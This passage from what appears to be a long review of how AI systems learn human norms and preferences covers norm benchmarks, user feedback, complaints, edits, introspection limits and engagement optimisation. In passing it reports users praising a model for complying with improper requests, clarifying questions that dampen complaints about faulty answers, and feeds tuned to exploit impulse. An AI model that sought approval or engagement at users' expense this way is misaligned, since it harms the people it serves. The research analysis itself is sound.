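Newer models do better. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 543 EgoNormia questions about clips with another person in view, and it chose the right action in 66.9% of them. These questions appear to be easier than the rest, since GPT-4o chose the right action in 56.7% of them but in only 45.1% of the full set. The raw scores therefore probably overstate the improvement since 2025.

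The remaining gap between models and people may partly reflect how EgoNormia was built. Two people had to agree on each answer, and the researchers settled any disagreements, so a high human score was likely. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the answers, and the reviewers often objected that the official choice neglected safety or coordination. In a clip about mowing a lawn, the official answer was about tidying up later and ignored the running mower. Li, Ma and colleagues also had 20 clips annotated twice, and agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to choose. Rezaei and colleagues have since published a verified subset of 200 EgoNormia questions.

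### Learning norms from what people do

If people cannot state a norm, a system might learn it from their behaviour. It may not even have to watch them, because people leave traces of their preferences in the places they use. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, using the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the vase, but people have walked through the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so they have probably been taking care.

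The method asks which preferences would make the present state of the room most likely. If $\theta$ stands for people's preferences, $s$ for the current state and $\tau$ for a possible sequence of past actions, then

$$P(s \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s} P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that people care about the vase. The vase has a 95% chance of surviving a month of people walking past if they care about it, and a 10% chance if they don't. Finding it intact raises the probability that they care to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the vase were on a high shelf where nobody could bump into it, it would almost certainly survive either way, so the robot would learn almost nothing from finding it intact.

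The researchers tested the method in small simulated grids. The robot learned to go around a vase that stood in people's way, but did not learn to avoid one that people would never have come near. The method also needs a model of how the room changes and how people act in it, so a robot that did not know vases could break would learn nothing from an intact one.

Personal distance is a good candidate for this approach because people keep it without being able to specify it. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who named the study of such distances proxemics in the 1960s, put the personal distance of the Americans he observed at about 45 to 120 centimetres. A robot can estimate such distances from recordings of how people walk past each other. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues did this with inverse reinforcement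 learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. The usual assumption is that people are more likely to take a route the less it costs them:

$$P(\text{route}) \propto e^{-\text{cost}}.$$

With two routes, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to routes instead of answers. Suppose people can walk straight past a stranger at half a metre or take a detour that is one metre longer, and 80 out of 100 take the detour. The direct route's total penalty must then be higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. If each metre of walking adds a penalty of 1, passing that close adds about 2.4, as much as walking 2.4 extra metres. This estimate comes from the routes people chose, without anyone having to state a distance or rate anything.

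Such an estimate holds only for conditions like those recorded. People stand close together on a crowded platform because they have no room, and a robot that copied their spacing in an empty hall would make people uncomfortable. People may also want more distance from a machine than from a person. When people wore robotic arms, for example, their skin responses were strongest when an arm came close.

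People also learn norms from how others react to a violation. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether AI models can do the same with 50 invented norms, which they could not have read about. An AI newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place with six to ten characters in total. A red cross briefly marks anyone who breaks the hidden norm, such as queuing in a zigzag. The newcomer must then complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

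Claude Opus 5 completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. People reached 88.0%, but this figure uses only the best performance on each of 25 norms.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm and hardly at all from seeing others keep it. A robot that learns this way would have to offend people before learning their norms. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that characters had to stay a minimum distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this rule without a penalty and kept the belief until it was penalised itself.

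Models can also copy behavior that suits someone else's role. When Jung and colleagues replaced the "none of the above" option in the 543 EgoNormia questions with an action visible in the clip, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%. Using an action from an unrelated clip lowered it only to 62.6%. One scene in the researchers' own test puts the model in the umpire's position behind home plate at a baseball game. Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, as the visible batter was doing. A system that learns norms from behavior must work out whom each norm applies to, as well as what people do.

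### When common conduct is a poor guide

Reactions can help separate a norm from a habit. Li and colleagues took the eight NormGym norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had performed perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody was penalised for lacking. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, though its performance fell on two of the eight. The penalties made the distinction easier to draw than it would be in real life, where disapproval may be only a glance and may come long after the offence.

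A system that sees only the result of people's behaviour has less evidence about what they value. Suppose an office kitchen is always clean. A robot using the method of Shah and colleagues might infer that everyone in the office values a clean kitchen and washes up. But perhaps one junior employee does all the washing-up because nobody else will. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, and a robot that learned to leave the dishes for her would preserve an unfair arrangement.

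Penalties do not show a newcomer whether a norm is just, because people also punish those who break unjust norms. Drivers, passengers and police enforced racial segregation on buses in the American South, and a newcomer who learned from their reactions would have learned to enforce it too. Some NormGym norms similarly reserve doors or seats for one social group, marked by shirt colour, and the newcomer succeeds only by complying. This is reasonable in a test of whether a model can discover a rule, but a high score does not show that the model can judge whether the rule should be followed.

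People may enforce a norm that most of them privately reject, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Everyone in an office might stay until seven because they believe their colleagues disapprove of leaving earlier, although each would rather go home at five. Records of when people leave would strengthen this mistaken belief, but an anonymous survey could correct it. Even if conduct generally reveals what people value, self-reports are therefore a useful check on norms learned from it, especially reports from the people those norms burden.

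## What richer written feedback can recover

A company that wants to know whether an answer made someone uneasy could ask them. The people who wore robotic arms and never pressed the stop button readily described their discomfort in interviews. Perhaps much of what text-only feedback loses is missing only because the form allows just a single click. If so, developers could recover it with a text box and would have little need for sensors.

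How much a written explanation reveals depends on what people know about their own reactions and what they are willing to write. A vegan who rejects a recipe with bacon knows the reason and would probably type it. Someone who found a reply about their divorce patronising may know why they disliked it but not say so, because typing takes effort, complaining feels rude or the subject is embarrassing. Someone who chose the second of two answers partly because it came second may not realise that the order mattered, so they could not report it.

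Politeness affects feedback even when a machine asks for it. In a 1999 experiment by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, people rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on paper or on another machine. Embarrassment also affects what people disclose. Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith reported in *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996) that people admitted to more drug use when they typed their answers privately than when an interviewer asked. A company could therefore recover some withheld reactions by collecting comments on a separate, anonymous form.

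### How many people give feedback

The most common reason people don't give feedback is probably that it takes effort. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. A language model detected sentiment, mostly negative, in their messages in about 8% of turns. Its labels matched human labels in 75% of a hand-checked sample.

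*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with an assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent, using logs that users had agreed to share. It found 65 clicks on the dislike button and 199 written complaints, but more than 10,000 repeated requests. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that when a service invited readers to vote on AI-written reviews of research papers, they voted on 2.5% of the comments.

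Two other studies used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4's labels for 88,920 of these conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify individual messages.

| Study | Clicked ratings | Signs of dissatisfaction in messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | 0.6% of turns | Negative wording in about 7% of turns |
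| Hong and colleagues | Dislikes in 0.16% of sessions | 10,337 repeats, 4,773 rephrasings, 199 complaints |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 2.5% of comments | – |
| Wang and colleagues | – | About 12% of conversations |
| Jin and colleagues | – | 26.5% of messages retry a request with feedback |

The rates in the last column differ partly because the studies define feedback differently. Jin and colleagues count as feedback any message that refines an earlier request, such as one asking for more detail, although someone can ask for more because they liked what they read. Detection is also unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the first follow-up messages, but GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of the feedback they had labelled in those conversations.

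People who give feedback are not a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, warns that users may be more likely to click a thumb after a very good or a very bad exchange. Satisfied people rarely write to say so, and only 1.25% of the messages that Jin and colleagues classified contained praise. Users may also praise a chatbot for the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for not refusing an improper request.

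Unhappy users also leave. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. Google developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant the following month (a correlation of 0.15). A company that learns from its logs will therefore get less and less feedback from the users it has disappointed most.

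### What words add to a click

The clearest measurement comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a language model plant one error in each of a set of good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback. The least informative feedback said only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs-down. The most informative explained how to fix it. A stronger model checked whether the error was gone:

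| Feedback given | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Explaining how to fix an answer helped about three times as much as only saying it was wrong. However, the model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback, so it always had exact information about the error, which real users often lack.

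The researchers therefore repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. With the complaint, the large model resolved 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without it. The small model resolved 53% with it and 26% without it. These figures are less certain, because the AI checker and a human annotator agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on the real cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

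This experiment is mainly about errors. The researchers kept only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, about half of them. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan, they left that complaint out because it reflected the user's personal taste. This filter is reasonable for training a general model, but it removes many of the preferences that a click doesn't explain.

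Written reasons can convey preference strength too. In the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, they added 0.89 bits, more than half of the 1.58-bit maximum for three possible strengths. But the annotators wrote the reasons to justify their ratings. If someone ticks "slightly better" and then writes that the answer is slightly better because it is shorter, the comment repeats the rating. A rating scale would capture the same information with less effort.

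Comments may also show a developer what to change. In the survey, researchers numerically represented the meanings of the two answers and the annotators' comments on them, then compared the difference between the comments with the difference between the answers. The two differences were weakly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07, which fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the comments.

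### A dispute over whether complaints help

Liu and colleagues had earlier found complaints less useful. They asked a strong model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from the original question alone. A reward model preferred the version written with the complaint in only 19% of cases. Fine-tuning on such rewrites improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, which uses longer questions from real users.

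Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges. They selected real cases in which only the rewrite made with the complaint fixed the problem. An AI judge that had not seen the complaint chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. It often preferred an answer that had better style but still contained the fault.

The results of Liu and colleagues partly support this explanation. When they showed the reward model the user's complaint, its preference for the rewrites based on complaints rose from 19% to 48%, still just under half. Written feedback therefore seems to carry information that AI judges miss, but a model that concentrates on one complaint may neglect the rest of the answer, while one that starts afresh can improve all of it.

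### From comments to a continuous reward

Adaptive Reward-Following (ARF) tries to recover preference strength from the wording of a comment. Zhang (2025) introduced it in *ARF-RLHF*, which appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in 2026. A small language model reads the user's next message and estimates the probability that its sentiment is positive, neutral or negative. The score is the positive probability minus the negative one:

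$$s = p_{\text{positive}} - p_{\text{negative}}.$$

A message rated 2% positive, 90% neutral and 8% negative gets a score of −0.06, so it hardly affects training. An enthusiastic message might score 0.9. A second scorer learns to predict these scores from the question and the answer, so it can score new answers that nobody has commented on. The language model then trains on the predicted scores instead of pairwise labels.

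Averaged over several tasks, ARF scored 3.3% higher than a standard reinforcement learning method and 7.6% higher than DPO. But the same scorer supplied the training preferences and measured the results, so the comparison shows which algorithm best satisfies the scorer and provides little evidence about which best satisfies people. On a dataset with real human labels, ARF had no advantage over DPO (34.1% against 34.2%). Zhang lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

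It is also doubtful that the scorer measures satisfaction, because sentiment in text can mislead much as a smile on a webcam can. The scorer was trained on tweets, everyday dialogues and other emotional texts, and classified 70% to 76% of such texts correctly. Someone who writes "My father died on Monday, can you shorten the notice?" sounds sad but may have no complaint about the draft. A polite user may write "Thanks, but could you try again?" after a useless answer.

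### Learning from complaints

DRIFT uses complaints without scoring their tone. The reply that the user complained about becomes the rejected answer in a training pair. The model being trained then reads the whole conversation, including the complaint, and writes a better reply, which becomes the chosen answer. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the process repeats with the improved model.

Using about 11,000 complaints from WildChat, DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7, while a rival method lowered the same model's score to 46.2. Both methods showed the model the complaint when it wrote the chosen answer, but DRIFT used the answer the user had disliked as the rejected one, while the rival used an answer the model had written itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that genuine dissatisfaction is an especially informative signal.

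Another explanation is that the rejected replies, which all came from earlier versions of ChatGPT, were worse than what the newer model could write. In the same experiments, a method called SPIN trained the model to imitate ChatGPT replies that users had liked, and the score fell to 37.9. If imitating even the liked replies lowers the score, training the model away from ChatGPT's replies might raise it, whatever users thought of them. Researchers could test this by using ChatGPT replies that nobody complained about as the rejected ones. If the gain stayed the same, the complaints would not be responsible for it.

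Jin and colleagues tested how much of their models' improvement came from users' follow-ups and how much from rewriting the answers. An AI judge, given a summary of the user's past conversations, predicted whether the user would prefer the model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on answers rewritten from scratch raised this to 46.3%, and training on answers rewritten with the user's follow-up raised it to 52.0%. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the follow-ups, though they added 5.7 percentage points.

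The gain also depended on filtering out bad examples, without which it shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Because reward models did the filtering, the method still relied on the kind of judgement the comments were meant to improve on. Ten people compared the trained model with the untrained one and preferred the trained one 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare it with the version trained on rewrites from scratch.

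Unlike most bodily signals, complaints can identify what was wrong with an answer. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet, wants only "yes" or "no", and complains after getting something else. The model then recalculates how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had seen the complaint beforehand. Where a word's probability drops, training makes the model less likely to use that word in future.

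Some methods use predicted follow-ups instead of real ones. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) scores an answer by the likelihood a language model assigns to various user reactions. This method matched strong reward models on several benchmarks. But a predicted reaction, like predicted gaze, contains no information about a particular reader beyond what is in the text.

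### Edits

Someone who corrects a chatbot's draft shows what they wanted without having to explain it. This makes edits useful for learning preferences that are hard to put into words. A manager may be unable to say why an email sounds cold but still know how to warm it up.

An edit can serve as a pairwise label, with the edited text preferred to the draft, and as an example to imitate. The amount of editing can also serve as a rough reward, since better drafts need fewer changes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses methods that use edits in these ways. Developers can also turn edits into a description of the person. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 writing assistant by Gao and colleagues that inferred a user's preferences from edits and used them to guide later drafts, without changing the language model.

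The amount of editing is a poor measure of preference strength. Changing "can" to "cannot" in a contract alters only one word but may matter more than rewriting the introduction. People also leave faults that are not worth fixing. An unedited draft may be perfect, or the user may have abandoned it, and the same ambiguity arises when nobody copies an answer.

### Clarifying questions

An assistant can also ask what someone wants before it answers. This requires less of the user than a complaint, because they only have to respond. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose useful questions. The method starts from a full profile of a user, turns it into questions and answers, and removes the answers one at a time. The model then learns to ask the questions that would restore the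 profile. Real people may not have such a complete profile to uncover. *TO-GATE* (2025), a similar method, relies on conversations simulated by GPT-4 and acknowledges that real ones could differ.

Questions can also change how people judge the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each task had strict requirements, such as installation within a week. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone received one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement.

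People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an unmet requirement if the assistant had asked about that part of the decision.

Some of the extra satisfaction was probably deserved, because the assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendations. The tailoring may also explain why people overlooked nearby faults. But clarifying questions, which recover preferences at the start of a conversation, can also suppress complaints at the end. A developer who learns from feedback could then mistake fewer complaints for better answers, even if the number of errors had not changed.

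### What people cannot report

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

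Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people often give one that sounds plausible, much as an outside observer would. This applies more to people's reasons than to their preferences. An annotator may correctly report preferring answer B but wrongly credit its clarity, when its length made the difference. A developer who then made every answer clearer would be acting on a sincere but mistaken comment.

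Critics argued that the experiments set an unfair test. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers could see the effect of position only by comparing many people, while each shopper had only their own choice as evidence. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse. Position would then have affected the order in which they examined the pairs, and they could truthfully deny having chosen a pair for its place in the row.

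Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a more limited use of self-reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report what they are thinking about while they do a task, and that errors arise mainly when they must remember or explain it afterwards. This suggests asking annotators to comment as they read, and treating "I'm lost here" as better evidence than a later explanation of why they chose response B.

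Asking for reasons can also alter the preference. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who analysed their reasons before rating strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. Annotators should therefore record their choice before being asked to explain it.

Ordinary pairwise labels can recover some of what people cannot report, if the developer varies the right factor. The researchers discovered that position influenced the shoppers by counting their choices, and a developer can detect the same bias in clicks by showing the two answers in a different order to different people. A pulse reading would not have revealed this bias, so people's inability to report an influence does not automatically justify using sensors.

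### Comparing words with bodily signals

To test whether sensor data adds anything to written feedback, researchers need both from the same people judging the same answers. The MultiPref and IFLLM datasets come close, but researchers have used them only to compare response times with stated preference strength, and mouse movements with workers' own labels. They did not test what sensor data adds beyond people's explanations.

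The quantity to measure extends the earlier test for added information. If $W$ is what the person wrote, it is

$$I(P; S \mid T, L, W),$$

the information that the signal $S$ gives about the preference $P$ when the text, the label and the comment are already known. The rival explanation predicts that this will be close to zero.

An experiment could have several hundred people compare chatbot answers on sensitive and ordinary subjects while researchers record their gaze, skin conductance and response times. After each choice, participants would rate how strongly they preferred the answer and how uneasy it made them, and write a short comment. A control group would only click the answer they preferred, to show whether the extra questions changed people's preferences. A week later, everyone would choose again between the same answers, without being reminded of their first choice, and pick an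 assistant to use for a real task of their own.

The researchers would then predict these later choices from the text and the click, adding the written feedback, the sensor data or both. They would also shuffle the sensor data between choices made by the same person to test whether any improvement in the predictions came from the reactions themselves.

The researchers could distinguish what people withhold from what they cannot report by randomly assigning participants to two groups. One group would comment under their own names without extra pay, and the other would comment anonymously and be paid for useful detail. If the sensors improved predictions only for the named, unpaid group, people had known about their reactions and withheld them, and better feedback forms would be enough. If the sensors improved predictions just as much for the anonymous, paid group, they would probably be detecting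 something that those people could not put into words.

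## Whether a reaction counts as a preference

Even if sensors detected a reaction that people could not put into words, a developer would still have to decide whether it was a preference and whether a chatbot should act on it. Better sensors cannot settle this, because a person's bodily reactions, clicks, words and considered opinions may all conflict.

### Reactions, choices and considered preferences

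Suppose a student asks a chatbot to mark an essay and receives two sets of comments, one blunt and accurate, the other flattering. The student feels hurt by the blunt comments. This hurt is a reaction, a change in body or feeling that happens whether or not the person wants it. The student then clicks on the flattering comments, which is a choice because the student could have clicked on the others.

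The next day, the student tells a friend that they would rather have honest marking, which is a stated preference. If the student still wants it after thinking about the exam and how much the comments hurt, it is an endorsed preference, meaning the student accepts it on reflection. That preference may rest on a value, such as writing well. A value is a standard by which people judge conduct and preferences, including their own.

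A developer who recorded only the student's face and click would conclude that the blunt comments were worse. In other cases, the reaction, the choice and the considered preference relate differently:

| Case | Reaction | Choice | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful criticism | Hurt | Clicks on the flattery | Wants the criticism |
| Horror film | Fear | Buys a ticket | Is glad to have been frightened |
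| Cigarette | Craving | Smokes | Wishes the craving would go away |
| Doctor with a foreign accent | Unease | Asks for another doctor | Is ashamed of the unease, or defends it |

A filmgoer who pays to be frightened wants the fear, so a system that treated it as an objection would spoil the film. Here the choice is a better guide than the reaction. When a smoker wants to quit, the craving and the purchase agree with each other, but both conflict with what the smoker wants on reflection. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but does not want to be moved by that desire. A system that learned from the smoker's craving and purchase would treat each as confirming the other and offer more cigarettes.

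The patient may disown the unease after thinking about it. But some people keep their prejudices after reflection, so endorsing a preference does not mean others should go along with it. The doctor has a claim to fair treatment whatever the patient feels. The unease could also have a better cause, such as the doctor ignoring a question, and skin conductance might be the same in both cases.

Considered preferences are also hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who defines them as the preferences someone would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia says there is no easy way to work these out from the person's actual preferences. Anyone who decides for that person risks imposing their own preferences. Developers therefore have to treat reactions, choices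 and words as evidence of considered preferences, and decide how much weight to give each.

### Behaviour as a roughly rational choice

One influential proposal treats nearly all human behaviour towards a machine as a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from the observation that people reveal what they want in many ways besides answering questions, for example by pushing a robot away or switching it off. They interpret each act as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, which may be implicit. If $C$ is the set of options and $r$ is the reward function that describes what the person wants, the probability of choosing option $c$ is

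$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The function $\psi$ translates each option into something the robot might do, because a reward function can score a robot's movements but not the press of a button. The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the person picks the better option. When the person compares two answers and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

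Suppose a robot is carrying hot soup through a kitchen and someone presses its off button. The person could instead have done nothing. Pressing the button makes the robot stand still, which has a reward of 0. Doing nothing lets it carry on, which has a reward of +2 if the person likes the route and −2 if they think it's dangerous. Before the button press, the robot considers it equally likely that the person likes the route or thinks it's dangerous.

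With $\beta = 1$, the person would switch the robot off 88% of the time if they thought the route dangerous and 12% of the time if they liked it. The button press therefore raises the probability that they think it dangerous from 50% to 88%. If the person is more erratic, with $\beta = 0.25$, the press raises it only to 62%. With $\beta = 0$, the person presses buttons at random, so the probability stays at 50%.

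The inference depends on correctly identifying the options the person had. Perhaps they switched the robot off because its motor was waking a baby and they had no way to make it quieter. If the robot wrongly assumes that they could have muted it, it will infer that they objected to the route. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because nobody can directly observe an implicit set of options.

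The method can also correct overly literal readings. People tend to reward or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. The researchers therefore interpret a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer could mean the answer was worse than usual rather than bad.

### The options behind a blush

Suppose a chatbot praises a user's love poem and the user blushes. To apply the formula, the developer would have to treat blushing and not blushing as the user's options, but the user could not have chosen either. Adjusting $\beta$ does not help. A low value would make the blush random, although blushes have causes, and a high value would imply that the user blushed because it served their purposes. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formula will not fit every kind of feedback.

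A developer could instead look for a choice the user made around the time of the blush, such as closing the window, changing the subject or asking for more praise. People can also choose whether to show some reactions. For example, the museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions for a game-playing program could have kept a straight face.

The other possibility is to treat the blush as a symptom. If $s$ is the signal and $r$ is what the person wants, Bayes' rule gives

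$$P(r \mid s) \propto P(s \mid r)\,P(r).$$

In the formula for choices, $P(s \mid r)$ comes from assuming that people are roughly rational. No similar assumption exists for a blush, so someone has to measure how often people blush when they welcome praise and how often they blush when they want it to stop. That requires knowing what those people wanted, usually from their words or choices. Researchers can sometimes set up the situation so that they know this in advance, as when they paid viewers according to a simulated taxi's score. But in ordinary use, a developer can learn what a blush means only by relying on the same kinds of evidence that the blush was supposed to improve on.

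### The argument that reactions are more honest

People who favour bodily signals often say that the body is more honest than words. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People sometimes misreport their preferences out of politeness, embarrassment or self-interest.
2. They cannot fake an involuntary reaction, because they do not control it.
3. Their preferences cause such reactions.
4. So when a person's reaction and words conflict, the reaction shows what the person really prefers.

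People sometimes misreport their preferences out of politeness, as when they rated a computer more kindly because that same computer asked for the rating. Bodily reactions vary in how much people can control them. Most people can produce a smile, but nobody can stop their sweat glands at will. Even a reaction that is hard to fake may not show a preference, because excitement, effort and surprise can produce the same bodily changes as dislike.

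Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the argument uses "honest" in two senses. The patient's unease is genuine, and a preference for familiar accents may have caused it. But a patient who says "I don't want to choose doctors by their accent" is also being honest. A reaction may be honest in the sense that nobody faked it, but the conclusion follows only if the reaction also has more authority than what the person sincerely says.

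The argument is stronger when someone has a reason to hide what they think. An employee whose manager reads all feedback may praise a scheduling assistant they dread using, and their reaction could show that the praise was insincere. But an anonymous survey might show the same thing, and the employee may have good reason to hide their opinion.

### Sen's critique of revealed preference

Economists have long debated a similar argument about choices. In revealed preference theory, they infer what people prefer from what they choose. The theory began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to free economics from unobservable quantities such as utility (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Some of its supporters hold that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in a person's choices.

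The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). Sen complained that economists gave each person a single ranking of options and expected it to represent the person's interests, welfare, opinions about what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that someone who saw no difference between these would be "a bit of a fool".

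Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels sick when they hear about torture is showing sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it is showing commitment. A skin sensor might detect sympathy but miss commitment, even if the committed person would give up more to stop the torture. Sen allowed for commitment by proposing that people also rank their own preference rankings. The smoker, for instance, ranks smoking above abstaining but would rather have the opposite ranking.

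Choices also depend on manners and beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her refusal doesn't mean she dislikes apples. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. The choice suggests that Sam likes wasabi, but Sam's face a second later would show otherwise. Reactions can sometimes correct mistaken inferences from choices, and words can do the same for reactions.

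Revealed preference theory still has defenders. Thoma argues that economists can often leave the psychology behind choices to other fields. According to Cyril Hédoin, other defenders consider Sen's critique harmless because the modern theory does not deny that people have motives, but Hédoin finds this reply only partly successful. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, take the opposite view, that preferences are as real as electrons and other things scientists cannot observe directly.

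A developer who wants to help people has to decide whether a reaction counts as a preference, though a shop that only wants to forecast sales may not. The developer has to decide because a smoker's past purchases predict the next one but do not settle whether an assistant should encourage it. Pulse readings would not settle that either.

### When more engagement means less benefit

Social media companies have already built large systems that learn from what people do in the moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these companies to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

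Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item in a feed has an average value of $v$ to the reflective self, and the time it takes would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability $q$. Once its interest is gone, the user gains nothing more but cannot leave until an item fails to attract the impulsive self. Each item attracts the impulsive self with probability $p$. The average number of items in a session and the average net benefit to the user are

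$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give these values:

| Change to the feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull on impulse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull on impulse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
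| Strongest pull the user tolerates | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two rows, sessions are equally long, but one feed is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth twice as much as the original. A company that sees only session length cannot tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company changes only how strongly the feed pulls on impulse, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. Engagement rises steadily up to that point, then drops to zero because any stronger pull makes the user quit.

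The company in this model wants to make its users happy but fails because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. Impulse does not always harm users, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. In that case, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

The model does not show how often real feeds behave this way. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which conflicts with the honesty argument. But if the assumption is right, recording people's pulse or gaze during a session would mostly add detail about the impulsive self, and the company would learn more by asking users afterwards whether they were glad they had spent the time.

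### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked real users that kind of question. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

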